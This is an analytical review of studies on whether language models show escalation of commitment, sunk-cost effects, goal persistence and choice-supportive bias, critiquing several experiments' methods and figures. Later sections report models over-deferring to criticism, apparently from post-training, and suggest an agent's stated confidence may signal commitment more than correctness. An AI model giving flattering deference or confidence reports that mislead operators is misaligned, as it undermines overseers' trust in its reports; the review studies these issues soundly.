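Barkett and colleagues also gave o4-mini the role of adviser. A vice-president has put the first 10 million into one division without consulting the model, and now asks its opinion on a plan for the next 20 million. The plan is either to reinvest in the same division or to move to the other one. The table shows the share of runs in which the model supported the plan, with 500 runs per cell.

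| How the division had done | Plan to reinvest in it | Plan to move to the other division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Badly | 0% | 12.6% |

The model supported reinvestment in 28 of 1,000 runs (2.8 per cent), all of them after a good result. Barkett and colleagues report support for escalation in 26 per cent of cases, but that figure counts support for any plan, including plans to leave the division.

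That would be a strong result against escalation if the rest of the table made sense, but most of the model's approvals were for leaving a division that was doing well. Barkett and colleagues label every plan to move "rational", whatever the division's results, and it is hard to see why leaving a successful division is rational. These approvals also conflict with their first experiment, in which the same model gave a successful division about 14 of the 20 million.

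After a bad result, the model supported only 63 of 1,000 plans. It rejected all of the plans to stay in the failing division and most of the plans to leave it. In these runs the prompt also included a statement that senior management was watching the decision closely, which may have made any plan look risky. Because the model rejected nearly every plan, these results don't show that it can recognise a bad one. No simple rule seems to explain all four cells, and a scoring error is a real possibility.

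Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini exchange three rounds of messages about a failing division before the final decision. In 249 runs, one copy played the vice-president, who decided alone, and the other played an assistant who could only advise. In the other 251 runs, the two were peers who decided together. The researchers report that the vice-presidents escalated in 46.2 per cent of their runs and the peers in 99.2 per cent of theirs.

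The paper does not define escalation. For the first experiment it reported how many millions the model allocated, but here it only classifies each run as an escalation or not. When the single model had chosen a division that then failed, it gave that division between 0 and 8 million of the 20 million. Nearly all of those runs count as escalation if giving the division any money qualifies, but none do if the threshold is more than half. Without a definition, readers cannot tell whether talking to a peer changed the model's behavior or whether only the way of counting it changed.

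The other figures in the study don't settle the question, and some of them conflict. A column that should give the average share of the money going to the consumer division shows 0.462 for the pairs with a vice-president and 0.992 for the peers, which are just the escalation rates again. The average for all the runs would then be

$$\frac{249 \times 0.462 + 251 \times 0.992}{500} \approx 0.73$$

but the same column gives it as 0.487.

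Barkett and colleagues report that the pairs' allocations to the two divisions differed by 12.7 million on average, a split of about 16.35 and 3.65 million. After a failure, the single model gave an average of 15.35 million to the division that had not failed and 4.65 million to the one that had. The pairs may have been dividing the money in much the same way.

The statistical test also contains a discrepancy. Barkett and colleagues say that about 68 escalations would be expected in each group if the relationship between the two models made no difference, but their own counts give about 182. The expected number of pairs that did *not* escalate is roughly 68. The mistake may be confined to that one sentence, or the two outcomes may have been swapped somewhere in the analysis, in which case peers almost never escalated. Their discussion doesn't settle which, because they count this experiment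 among those that showed rational decision-making and then warn about near-universal escalation in it. Their results are online, so a recount should be possible. Until someone does one, the 99.2 per cent figure is weak evidence that groups of agents escalate.

### An executive with everything to lose

The last variation leaves less doubt about what the model did. In it, o4-mini plays a vice-president of finance who has championed one division for more than twenty years. That division is in decline while its rival is gaining. The vice-president has stock options that depend on the failing division, a reputation and a job at risk, a divorce in progress, and a child's college fees to pay. The model is told to divide 50 million dollars as a leader who faces sunk costs and cares about reputation and legacy.

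On average, o4-mini gave the failing division 68.95 per cent of the money. In 97.45 per cent of the 2,000 runs, it gave that division at least 60 per cent. Barkett and colleagues conclude that language models can escalate their commitment and will do so under enough pressure.

The experiment has no control group. Every run used the same role with all of its pressures, and Barkett and colleagues compared the answers only with an even split, which an unbiased decider would not necessarily choose. The failing division got about a quarter of the money in the first experiment, which suggests that the pressures made a difference, but the two prompts also differed in the sums, the information and the story. Even if the pressures did cause the change, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

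The answers are also strangely uniform. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61 per cent, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60 per cent, so at least a quarter of the runs gave exactly the first figure and at least another quarter gave exactly the second. Because the model was mostly alternating between a couple of stock answers, the two thousand runs are much less informative than two thousand separate judgements.

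This probably doesn't measure a bias. The stock options give the character a financial reason to favour the failing division, so a rational vice-president might do the same at the company's expense, as managers sometimes do in real projects. The prompt also describes a person whom almost any reader would expect to protect the division. A novelist asked to continue the story would probably have the character do so, and that wouldn't show that the novelist was prone to escalation of commitment.

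Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran into this problem with a much simpler role. In that experiment, another character makes a demanding request of the model, in some cases after doing it an unrequested favour. People usually agree more often after a favour. The model always agreed when one sentence in the prompt described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never agreed when the sentence described it as sceptical and independent-minded, whether or not it had received the favour. Bose concludes that in such cases "the experiment measures the persona, not the effect". The vice-president's role is far more specific than either description, since it practically identifies the division to protect.

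Better controls could separate the explanations. If the prompt kept the twenty years of support but dropped the stock options and the threat to the job, a continued preference for the failing division would point to commitment. If the options depended on the rival division instead, a self-interested character would switch. An experimenter could also ask the model, outside any role, which division the company should fund. If it named the healthier one but funded the other when playing the vice-president, it would be following the role rather than misjudging the investments.

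Obedience to a role can still matter in practice. Developers often tell an agent who it is and what it is responsible for, and an agent told that its reputation depends on a project may act accordingly. The remedy in that case would be to rewrite the instructions. An inherited tendency would be harder to remove because it would appear regardless of the instructions.

### Models that have read the experiments

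Most people who take part in a psychology experiment have never heard of it, but a language model was probably trained on many accounts of the famous ones, including their results and the lessons textbooks draw from them. Barkett and colleagues did little to disguise their experiment. They kept the outline of Staw's investment story and even its dates, 1967 for the first decision and 1972 for the second, which would look odd in a new business case.

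Bose illustrates the difficulty with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. A participant has to say which of three lines matches a reference line after several people working for the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. If a model does too, it may be susceptible to social pressure, but it may also have recognized the experiment and acted as participants are supposed to, or it may be repeating figures it has seen.

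Recognizing Staw's exercise could change a model's answer in either direction. The model might imitate the students and put more money into the failing division, or it might apply the moral that usually comes with the story and take the money out. When o4-mini cut its investment, it could have been weighing costs and benefits or reciting a lesson about them. Both would produce the same answer in the exercise, but they could lead to different decisions in an agent's ordinary work, where nothing resembles a textbook case.

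Bose therefore varied two things independently: whether the prompt named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether it used the textbook story or an invented one with the same structure, which the model is less likely to have seen. For sunk costs, Bose compared how often the model chose to continue a project when the prompt mentioned an earlier investment and when it did not. The table shows three of the effects in gpt-oss-120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download. The framing effect is a stronger preference for a safe option over a gamble when the prompt describes the outcomes as gains instead of losses. All figures are percentages or percentage-point differences.

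| Effect | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity to a wrong majority | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 39.2 | 37 |
| Framing | 2.0 | 1.9 | 61.9 | 78.7 | 50 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The first two rows show how badly a single version of a test can mislead. The named, textbook version alone would suggest that the model is far more conformist than people are, but the effect disappears when the name is removed. When the model followed the majority, it sometimes stated the correct answer first and then changed it to match the group's. An invented story can also reveal that an effect depends on the textbook version. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, followed the wrong majority in 46.2 per cent of textbook cases when Bose named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, but in only 3.8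 per cent of invented ones, which suggests that Llama was drawing on its memory of the original.

By contrast, nothing produced a sunk-cost effect. Bose repeated the four versions with the sentences that describe the model as agreeable or sceptical, giving twelve combinations with 160 answers each. The effect was exactly zero in nine of them. The largest effect in the other three was 1.9 percentage points, with the model less likely to continue after an earlier investment.

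This is more informative than finding no effect in isolation, because the same model acted out two other human effects as soon as the prompt named them, so it could play the experimental subject. The difference may come from what people write about the experiments. Accounts of Asch's study mostly report what participants did, whereas the term "sunk cost" nearly always comes with advice to ignore it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sunk cost effect was also absent when the story was new and the prompt didn't name the effect. But a model could still recognise the outline, since business stories that mention past spending and poor prospects usually lead to a lesson about sunk costs.

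### How much a zero rules out

Bose's prompts state that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. This makes the right answer clear, but it also makes a small sunk-cost effect very hard to detect. Let $V$ be the net value of continuing after subtracting the value of the best alternative, and let $s$ be the extra weight that a decider gives to past spending. The decider continues if

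$$V + s > 0$$

Suppose that continuing is worth $V = -5$ and past spending adds $s = 1$. The total is −4, so the decider abandons the project, as it would have with no past spending. The experimenter records no effect even though $s$ is positive. Past spending changes the decision only if $V$ lies between −1 and 0, where the choice is already close.

The result rules out an effect large enough to make a model continue a plainly bad project, as most students did in the aircraft vignette. But the human effect tends to be smaller when researchers remove the good reasons for continuing. A language model could have inherited this smaller tendency and still score zero on Bose's test. A better test would offer projects ranging from clearly bad to clearly good and look for a shift in the point at which the model gives up.

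Bose also acknowledges that the sunk-cost experiment used only gpt-oss-120B, with one fixed scenario for the textbook version and another for the invented one. A different story might give a different result. Bose does cite another 2026 study, by Pagliaro, which found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight models it tested, so the result is probably not peculiar to one model. However, Pagliaro did not compare named with unnamed versions, and found that for most biases the wording of the prompt caused more uncertainty than chance did.

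All of these experiments also take place entirely in text. The model reads that somebody has spent money and states a decision, but it has spent nothing itself. A hypothetical investment is probably less of a problem in experiments on people, who have lost money before and can imagine losing it again. For an agent, the past investment would be a long record of its own searches, edits and failed attempts, which it has to reread before each new step. That record could hold the agent's attention on the old approach in a way that one sentence about 10 million dollars does not. It could equally contain the evidence that the approach isn't working. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* and *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) come closer to that situation because they follow a model through a series of its own actions.

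## A fishing game that measures when people and models abandon a goal

*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which players build up an investment themselves and lose it if they change course. A later study gave the same game to language models.

The player fills fishing nets and scores a point only when a net is full. Each round, the game offers some quantity of crab, octopus and fish, and the player takes one of the three. A net can hold only one kind of seafood, so the player adds to the catch by taking the same kind again and loses it by switching to another. Because the main session lasts 300 rounds, the best strategy is to fill each net in as few rounds as possible.

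Nets hold between 12 and 72 units. Offers start near 6 units and drift a little from round to round. In any round, each kind's offer also has a 10 per cent chance of jumping to between 3 and 9 units above its starting value, and a 10 per cent chance of falling to between 3 and 9 units below it.

### When to empty the net

Suppose a net holds 33 units, the player starts with crab, and crab and octopus are both offered at 5.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume offers stay the same after the change shown in each row.

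| What happens | Crab in net | Crab offer | Octopus offer | Rounds to finish with crab | Rounds to fill with octopus | Rounds saved by switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Octopus jumps early | 10.6 | 5.3 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Octopus jumps late | 26.5 | 5.3 | 13 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Crab collapses late | 26.5 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

In the first row, the player has taken crab twice when the octopus offer jumps. Catching the remaining 22.4 units of crab would take five more rounds, while octopus would fill an empty net in three, so the player should discard the crab and switch. If the same jump comes after five rounds of crab, the player should keep taking crab. In the last row, the net is as full as it was after those five rounds, but crab has become so scarce that starting again with octopus is faster.

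The fish already in the net should affect the decision only by reducing the number of rounds still needed. The same forward-looking rule applies to projects.

Real offers keep changing, so Holton and colleagues used a program that simulates many possible futures and averages the number of rounds each choice would need. Let $V$ be the number of rounds that switching is expected to save. For each player, they estimated the probability of switching as

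$$P(\text{switch}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 V)}}$$

where $\beta_0$ reflects the player's general readiness to switch and $\beta_1$ reflects how strongly the player responds to the rounds at stake. The indifference point is the value of $V$ at which the player is equally likely to switch or stay:

$$\text{IP} = \frac{-\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

A player with $\beta_0 = -1.5$ and $\beta_1 = 0.5$ has an indifference point of 3, meaning the player switches half the time when switching would save three rounds. The same player switches 18 per cent of the time when switching would make no difference. An indifference point of zero is optimal. A positive value means the player holds on to a goal too long, and a negative value means the player leaves too early, even when leaving would add rounds.

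### Why people hold on too long

Holton and colleagues found that the 30 people who played the game in a brain scanner were biased towards sticking with their current goal. Their average indifference point was 3.17, according to the later study. Someone with that score would probably keep the crab in all three rows of the table, although switching is better in two of them.

The bias grew as the net filled, even after accounting for the real advantage of having a nearly full net. This resembles the completion effect that Conlon and Garland found, but a fuller net has usually taken more rounds to fill, so the game does not fully separate the effects of progress and past effort.

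Holton and colleagues call the two reasons for abandoning a goal "temptation" (a better alternative) and "frustration" (a collapse in the current offer). Both affected players less as the net filled, but the effect of temptation fell more. A player with a nearly full net might notice that the crab had run out and still pay little attention to a large offer of octopus.

Holton and colleagues explain this by selective attention. In a separate session, they flashed pictures of the three animals before each round and asked players to click where each had appeared. The answers had no effect on the fishing. Players remembered the position of the animal they were collecting better than the others, and more so the longer they had pursued it. Players whose memory favored that animal most also tended to stick with their goal longest in the scanner session (a correlation of 0.50).

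The scans suggest that the bias involves the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Between decisions, activity there rose as people's nets filled, most strongly in those with the largest bias. That correlation does not show that the region causes the bias, so Holton and colleagues also tested 23 patients with brain damage, five of whom had damage in this region. Those five stuck with their goals less than the other patients, filled their nets faster, and did about as well as healthy people of the same age. Five patients is a very small sample, but a general impairment would not easily explain why they filled their nets faster.

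If attention is the cause, people can stick with a goal too long because they notice the alternatives less, without any wish to defend a decision or avoid waste. Some of the measured bias may also come from misjudged odds. The program that sets the standard uses the exact probabilities of every jump, while the players had about 20 minutes of training. A player who overestimates the chance that crab will recover will also stay too long.

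The same tendency could be useful outside the laboratory. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) argue that sticking to a goal saves the effort of constant reconsideration, protects long-term plans from passing temptations and lets other people rely on those plans. The fishing game rewards none of this. The paper also describes an experiment in which adults and children stuck with a goal they had only selected and not yet invested in, so a positive indifference point doesn't prove a sunk-cost effect.

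### Five models play the game

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* reports 40 runs of a text version of the game for each of five models. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B are general-purpose models. The fifth, Centaur, is a language model that researchers trained further on human choices in psychology experiments. Each prompt listed the model's choices and catches from the earlier rounds.

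| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled | Chose the best option when leaving a worse one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than humans | Too few switches to calculate |

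Claude switched once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. That is 10 switches in 12,000 rounds, which makes its indifference point infinite in theory. The game shuffled the order of the offers every round, so Claude was not just picking the first item on the list. At the other extreme, Centaur switched so readily that, based on its score, it would switch in all three rows of the earlier table, including the one where switching loses a round.

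Although all the models learned from large amounts of human text, some held on to their goals longer than was optimal and others gave them up too early. A prediction that AI agents will hold on to their goals as people do would have been about right for two of these models in this game and badly wrong for two others.

Holding on to a goal too long also did surprisingly little harm to performance. GPT-5 was significantly more persistent than people but filled only 5 per cent fewer nets. Centaur filled about half as many as people did, partly because it chose worse options when it abandoned a goal.

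### What a similar score can hide

Neither Gemini's nor Qwen's indifference point differed significantly from people's. But Qwen filled significantly fewer nets than people and more often switched to the wrong kind of seafood, so the study attributes its apparently human bias to generally poor play. Gemini matched people on all three measures, though its runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.53 for the indifference point, compared with 1.63 for people.

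Holton and colleagues had also published their data, so the study could not rule out that Gemini had been trained on human choices for the same sequences of offers it was given. If it had, Gemini's score would be weak evidence that the model had picked up a general human tendency from ordinary text.

The prompt's wording could also have influenced the scores. It included the warning that after a switch "ALL seafood currently in your net is LOST" (capitals in the original). This is accurate but emphasises the loss, and more neutral wording might have produced more switching.

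Claude's near-total refusal to switch seems to reflect a tendency to repeat itself in these games, whether or not it had anything to lose, rather than extreme commitment. In the same study's main experiment, players choose which of six potions to brew and try to guess the recipe. They can change potions in any round without losing progress. Claude still chose the same potion as in the previous round 93 per cent of the time, although only 7 per cent of its attempts succeeded. Each recipe has at most 24 possible orderings, and Claude had 144 rounds of free choice, so it was not searching methodically.

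GPT-5 and Qwen repeated their choice of potion about as often as Claude, but mostly because they had found a recipe that worked. In the fishing game, the three models behaved very differently from one another. A model's persistence score on one task is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in another.

### Why Centaur's result is hard to interpret

Centaur's score is the most surprising, because its developers trained it to behave like people in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They corrected its predictions only for the words that recorded a human choice, so it learned to predict what people did rather than the wording of the instructions.

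Centaur gave the actual choices of people it had not seen a typical probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama. But in that test, the model receives each person's real earlier choices before it predicts the next one. If someone has chosen crab four times in a row, it is easy to guess that they will choose crab again. In the fishing game, Centaur had to continue from its own choices, so one odd switch could lead to another. Binz and colleagues recognised that this is a harder test, but they found human-like behaviour in three other tasks when the model worked from its own choices. The difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the fishing result.

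The prompt format may have contributed. According to the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Centaur's training data marked each human choice with pairs of angle brackets, and prompts work best when they do the same. The fishing prompt printed in the study doesn't have them. Centaur also often gave answers that were not among the options, so the researchers had to ask again.

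Erratic choices can produce a negative indifference point in a player with no particular wish to leave. Suppose a player switches two times out of three when switching would make no difference, which is what choosing at random among three kinds would produce. Then $\beta_0 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the player responds only moderately to the offers, with $\beta_1 = 0.4$, the indifference point is

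$$\frac{-0.69}{0.4} \approx -1.7$$

which is almost exactly Centaur's score. Centaur did respond to the offers, since it usually picked the best one when it left a worse one, but its score could come from a mixture of sensible choices and noise.

The potion game supports this reading. Centaur kept the same potion as its goal 35 per cent of the time under the standard setting, and 99 per cent of the time when the researchers set its "temperature", which controls how much chance enters a model's answers, to zero. The study reports no such comparison for the fishing game.

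*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models human behavior without proposing any of the mental processes behind it. Even if Centaur had matched the human score of 3.17 exactly, that would not have shown that it has the narrowing of attention that seems to produce the score in people. For the same reason, Centaur's failure to reproduce the score is poor evidence that training on human choices cannot make a model persistent.

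### Orders to stop and newer models

The fishing game measures only persistence, because nobody tells the player to stop. An order to cancel would also differ from temptation and frustration, since it would not offer a better catch or make the current one scarce. The fact that Claude disregarded better offers therefore does not show how it would respond to such an order.

The researchers warn that newer models may behave differently, and how a model is run can matter as much as its age. In the potion game, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort. When the researchers asked models to reason step by step before choosing a potion, Gemini's rate of repeating its choice fell from 53 to 30 per cent and Qwen's from 94 to 69 per cent, while GPT-5's rose from 93 to 98 per cent. They did not report the same test for the fishing game, where working out the remaining rounds might help a model decide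 when to leave.

The one newer model in the study, GPT-5.4, played only the potion game, through a web page like the one people had used. It repeated its previous choice of potion 84 per cent of the time and, unlike GPT-5, often kept trying recipes that had already failed. GPT-5 had played in text, so the difference could come from either the web page or the model.

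## Whether models hold to earlier work because it is their own

Every player in the fishing game fills its own net, so the game can't show whether a player would more easily give up a net that someone else had filled. Self-justification theory predicts that it would, because only the player who made the earlier choices has anything to defend. But people also respond to money that others have spent, so ownership is at most part of the explanation for humans. It may be a smaller part for language models.

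A model might also stick with its earlier work for a simpler reason: text tends to carry on as it began. A language model produces each new piece of text from its context, which consists of its instructions, the earlier messages and the record of its actions so far. Ten searches about one committee make an eleventh more likely, whoever ran the first ten. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to keep the earlier work the same and change only whose work it is.

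### Ten searches down a dead end

Xiao and Yu, in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this on agents that answer questions by searching small collections of fictional documents. One question asks which organization the curator of an event called the Norwick Trials founded. The answer takes four documents to establish:

1. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory's delegation.
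2. Dagny Hollman led that delegation and was the curator.
3. Hollman left the observatory in 1951 and set up a new organization in Harrowgate.
4. Cobalt Laboratories opened in Harrowgate in 1951, with Hollman as its founding director.

A second chain of documents leads from the event's organizing committee to someone called Ilsa Kalvane and then to a company called Meridian Analytics. It never connects to the curator, so an agent that follows it can't find the answer.

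Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu inserted ten searches along the wrong chain into its record, with their results, as though the agent had already made them. In a control version, the ten inserted searches took up about the same amount of text but returned unrelated documents. In a third version, they inserted no searches. The agent then had 12 tool calls, not counting the inserted searches. Xiao and Yu recorded a switch if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

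Let $p_0$ be the share of collections in which the agent switches with no history, $p_N$ the share after ten neutral steps, and $p_D$ the share after ten dead-end steps. The total fall in switching then splits into two parts:

$$p_0 - p_D = (p_0 - p_N) + (p_N - p_D)$$

The first bracket is the effect of having a long record of any kind, and the second is the further effect of a record that follows the dead end. For Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, the figures in percentage points are

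$$100 - 23.5 = (100 - 87) + (87 - 23.5) = 13 + 63.5$$

so most of the fall came from what the record contained rather than from its length.

| Model | Switched after neutral steps | Switched after dead-end steps | Fall due to the dead end, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
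| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Eight of the nine models switched less after dead-end work, but seven of those eight still switched in more than 82 per cent of the collections. The effect also did not grow steadily with the amount of work. Qwen3-Next's switching had already dropped sharply after two dead-end steps, and the other models' switching declined little or not at all between two and ten steps.

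Sunk cost is a doubtful explanation for this. The neutral history has just as many steps as the dead-end history, so the two agents appear to have spent the same effort, only in different places. The dead-end history also gives the agent leads to follow, and one of them, Meridian Analytics, is an organization, as the question requires. An agent that mistook Meridian Analytics for the answer would stop searching and be counted as failing to switch. The prompt also included an instruction, after the inserted searches, to continue "from where you left off", so an agent that carried on with the committee may just have been following instructions.

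### The same searches with a different owner

Xiao and Yu tested ownership separately. They summarized the ten dead-end searches in one line each and placed the summary before the question. One version introduced the summary as the agent's own work so far, and the other as notes from a previous assistant. If agents defend their own work, they should switch more often when the work is credited to the other assistant.

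None of the ten models tested showed a detectable difference in how often it switched after its own work compared with someone else's. For eight of them, Xiao and Yu could rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next, by far the most susceptible to the dead end, switched 8 points less often after someone else's work, the opposite of what self-justification predicts. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

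The test had little chance of finding an ownership effect in most of the models, though. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was exactly zero, and the reported margin of error is what the calculation gives when an agent leaves the dead end in every collection under both wordings. An agent that always leaves can't leave more often when the work is described as someone else's.

Opus 5 stayed on the dead end in 15 per cent of collections when the searches appeared in its record as tool calls, but apparently never when it read the same searches as a summary. The summary was much shorter and left out most of the search results, so either its format or its length could explain the difference. In this model, how the earlier work was presented seems to have mattered more than whose work it was. Qwen3-Next provides the best single test of ownership, because its switching rate had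 plenty of room to rise or fall, and its results did not support self-justification.

The agent had not run the inserted searches itself in any of these tests. A language model's only memory of a task is the record it reads, so a forged record may affect it just as a real one would. But the model might never have chosen those searches, and might treat them differently as a result. Xiao and Yu therefore ran an exploratory version in which the agents ran the searches themselves. The search tool favored the dead end for the first five searches and then returned normal results. The table shows results for four of the ten models.

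| Model | Runs that reached a normal search | Switched, among those runs | Switched, among all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83.0% | 99.4% | 82.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8% | 48.7% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-Next | 12.5% | 96.0% | 12.0% |

On its own, the last column makes Qwen3-Next look extremely stubborn, because only 25 of its 200 runs reached a sixth search. It switched in 24 of those 25. The other runs ended before the agent had any real opportunity to change direction, perhaps because it answered early or used up its calls opening documents.

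The middle column has the opposite problem, because the runs in which an agent keeps searching after five poor results may be the ones in which it was already likely to try something else. Ott and colleagues raised a similar objection to the experiments on rats. The exploratory version also had no neutral condition and no condition in which another agent had done the searching. Most agents that kept going left a dead end they had followed themselves, with Haiku 4.5 as the exception, but we can't tell from this whether they would have left another agent's dead end sooner.

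### A model that reads its own earlier answer

Ownership made a large difference in a simpler task. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's small model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, with a prompt that either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described advice from an invented second model, whose accuracy was given as anything from 50 to 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

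| How often the model changed the first answer | Answer hidden | Answer displayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Advice disagreed with the answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with all latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Prompt attributed the answer to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people who come to favor an option because they chose it. Part of the gap in the first row is unsurprising, because a model that cannot see its first answer has to answer again, and the randomness in its output is enough to change some uncertain answers. But showing the model its answer also raised the probability it gave to that answer by about 21 percentage points, although this added no new evidence about the city.

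In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was simply copying the displayed answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time and a correct one only 8.8 per cent of the time, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. But it left an obviously wrong answer in place about a quarter of the time, so the displayed answer may still have had some influence.

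The other possibility was that models rely more on what is in the prompt than on facts they learned in training. In the test with invented cities, the prompt contained both the earlier answer and the evidence, a list of all 400 latitudes. The bias was about as large as before.

The last row of the table shows the direct test of ownership. When the prompt said that the first answer came from another model of similar size, displaying that answer made no significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive to stay consistent with one's own answers.

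However, the prompt that attributed the answer to another model also described that model's accuracy as unknown, whereas the original prompt gave no information about the accuracy of Gemma's own answers, which was about 76 per cent. A reader who sees "accuracy unknown" next to an answer, followed by advice from a source with 80 per cent accuracy, has good reason to ignore the first answer regardless of whose it is. A fairer comparison would give the same accuracy in both prompts or in neither.

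The experiment still counts against the simplest version of the continuation account, in which a model repeats whatever answer it has just read. The only changes Kumaran and colleagues describe are to the second prompt, so the answer seems to have stayed in the same place in the conversation. If the model were only repeating it, the new description should not have mattered.

### Too ready to accept criticism

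A decider that wanted to defend its earlier choice would give too little weight to opposing advice. Gemma gave it too much. Suppose that a model is 80 per cent confident in option B, and an adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time recommends A. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in B should become

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

so it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as this rule allows, on average. In the example, that would turn a fall of 17 points into one of 43, leaving the model 37 per cent confident in B, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with the first answer moved its confidence by only slightly more than it should have.

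Displaying the first answer weakened this reaction without removing it. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma still reacted twice as strongly to opposing advice as the rule allows, even after they accounted for the boost from seeing its own answer. Displaying the answer had even less effect on GPT-4o, which changed its answer after opposing advice 87.9 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 83.8 per cent when it was shown. For OpenAI's o1-preview, displaying the answer cut the overall rate of changed answers from 42.6 to 18.1 per cent.

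The models thus kept their own answers when nobody objected, and often gave them up when somebody did. Post-training may partly explain why they gave them up, since, as Kumaran and colleagues suggest, rewarding answers that people like can make a model too deferential. This is only indirect evidence about cancellation, because the models received advice about the latitude of a city, not an order to stop work. But it gives little reason to expect a model to defend its earlier choices more strongly because someone has challenged them.

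A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that models' reports of confidence partly express this readiness to stand by an answer. Kumaran asked models a question and how confident they were, and only afterwards let them either give the answer to a user or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would withdraw its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities the models internally assigned to the options showed no such gap.

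Kumaran did not test answers that came from someone else, so these results could reflect ownership or any other cause of commitment. Whatever the cause, if an operator asks an agent how sure it is that its current approach will work, a high figure may mainly indicate that the agent will continue with it.

### Essays for and against Vladimir Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o an essay-writing version of the dissonance experiments behind Staw's theory. People who write an essay against their own opinion change that opinion more if they believe they chose to write the essay, and often hardly change it if someone ordered them to write.

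GPT-4o wrote an essay favorable to Putin, hostile to him, or on an unrelated topic in statistics. It was then told to disregard the essay and give its true view of him on four questions about his leadership. In the first study, with 150 runs, its ratings moved about one standard deviation in the direction of the essay it had written.

Lehr and colleagues' second study had 900 runs. In half of them, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but added that they already had plenty of essays of one kind and that the other kind would be more useful. The table gives average ratings in standard deviations, with higher figures more favorable to Putin.

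| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favorable to Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Hostile to Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the unrelated essay in the same column, the favorable essay raised the ratings by 0.95 without a choice and 1.24 with one. The hostile essay lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09. Offering a choice therefore increased the shift by about a third in both directions. It did not seem to produce better essays. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, score all 600 essays about Putin, and controlling for those scores did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

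About three-quarters of the shift occurred even when the model had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be explained by a "context window effect", in which favorable text about Putin makes further favorable text more likely. They argue that this effect can't explain the additional shift when the model had a choice, which they regard as a sign of a machine counterpart to the human self, though not of consciousness.

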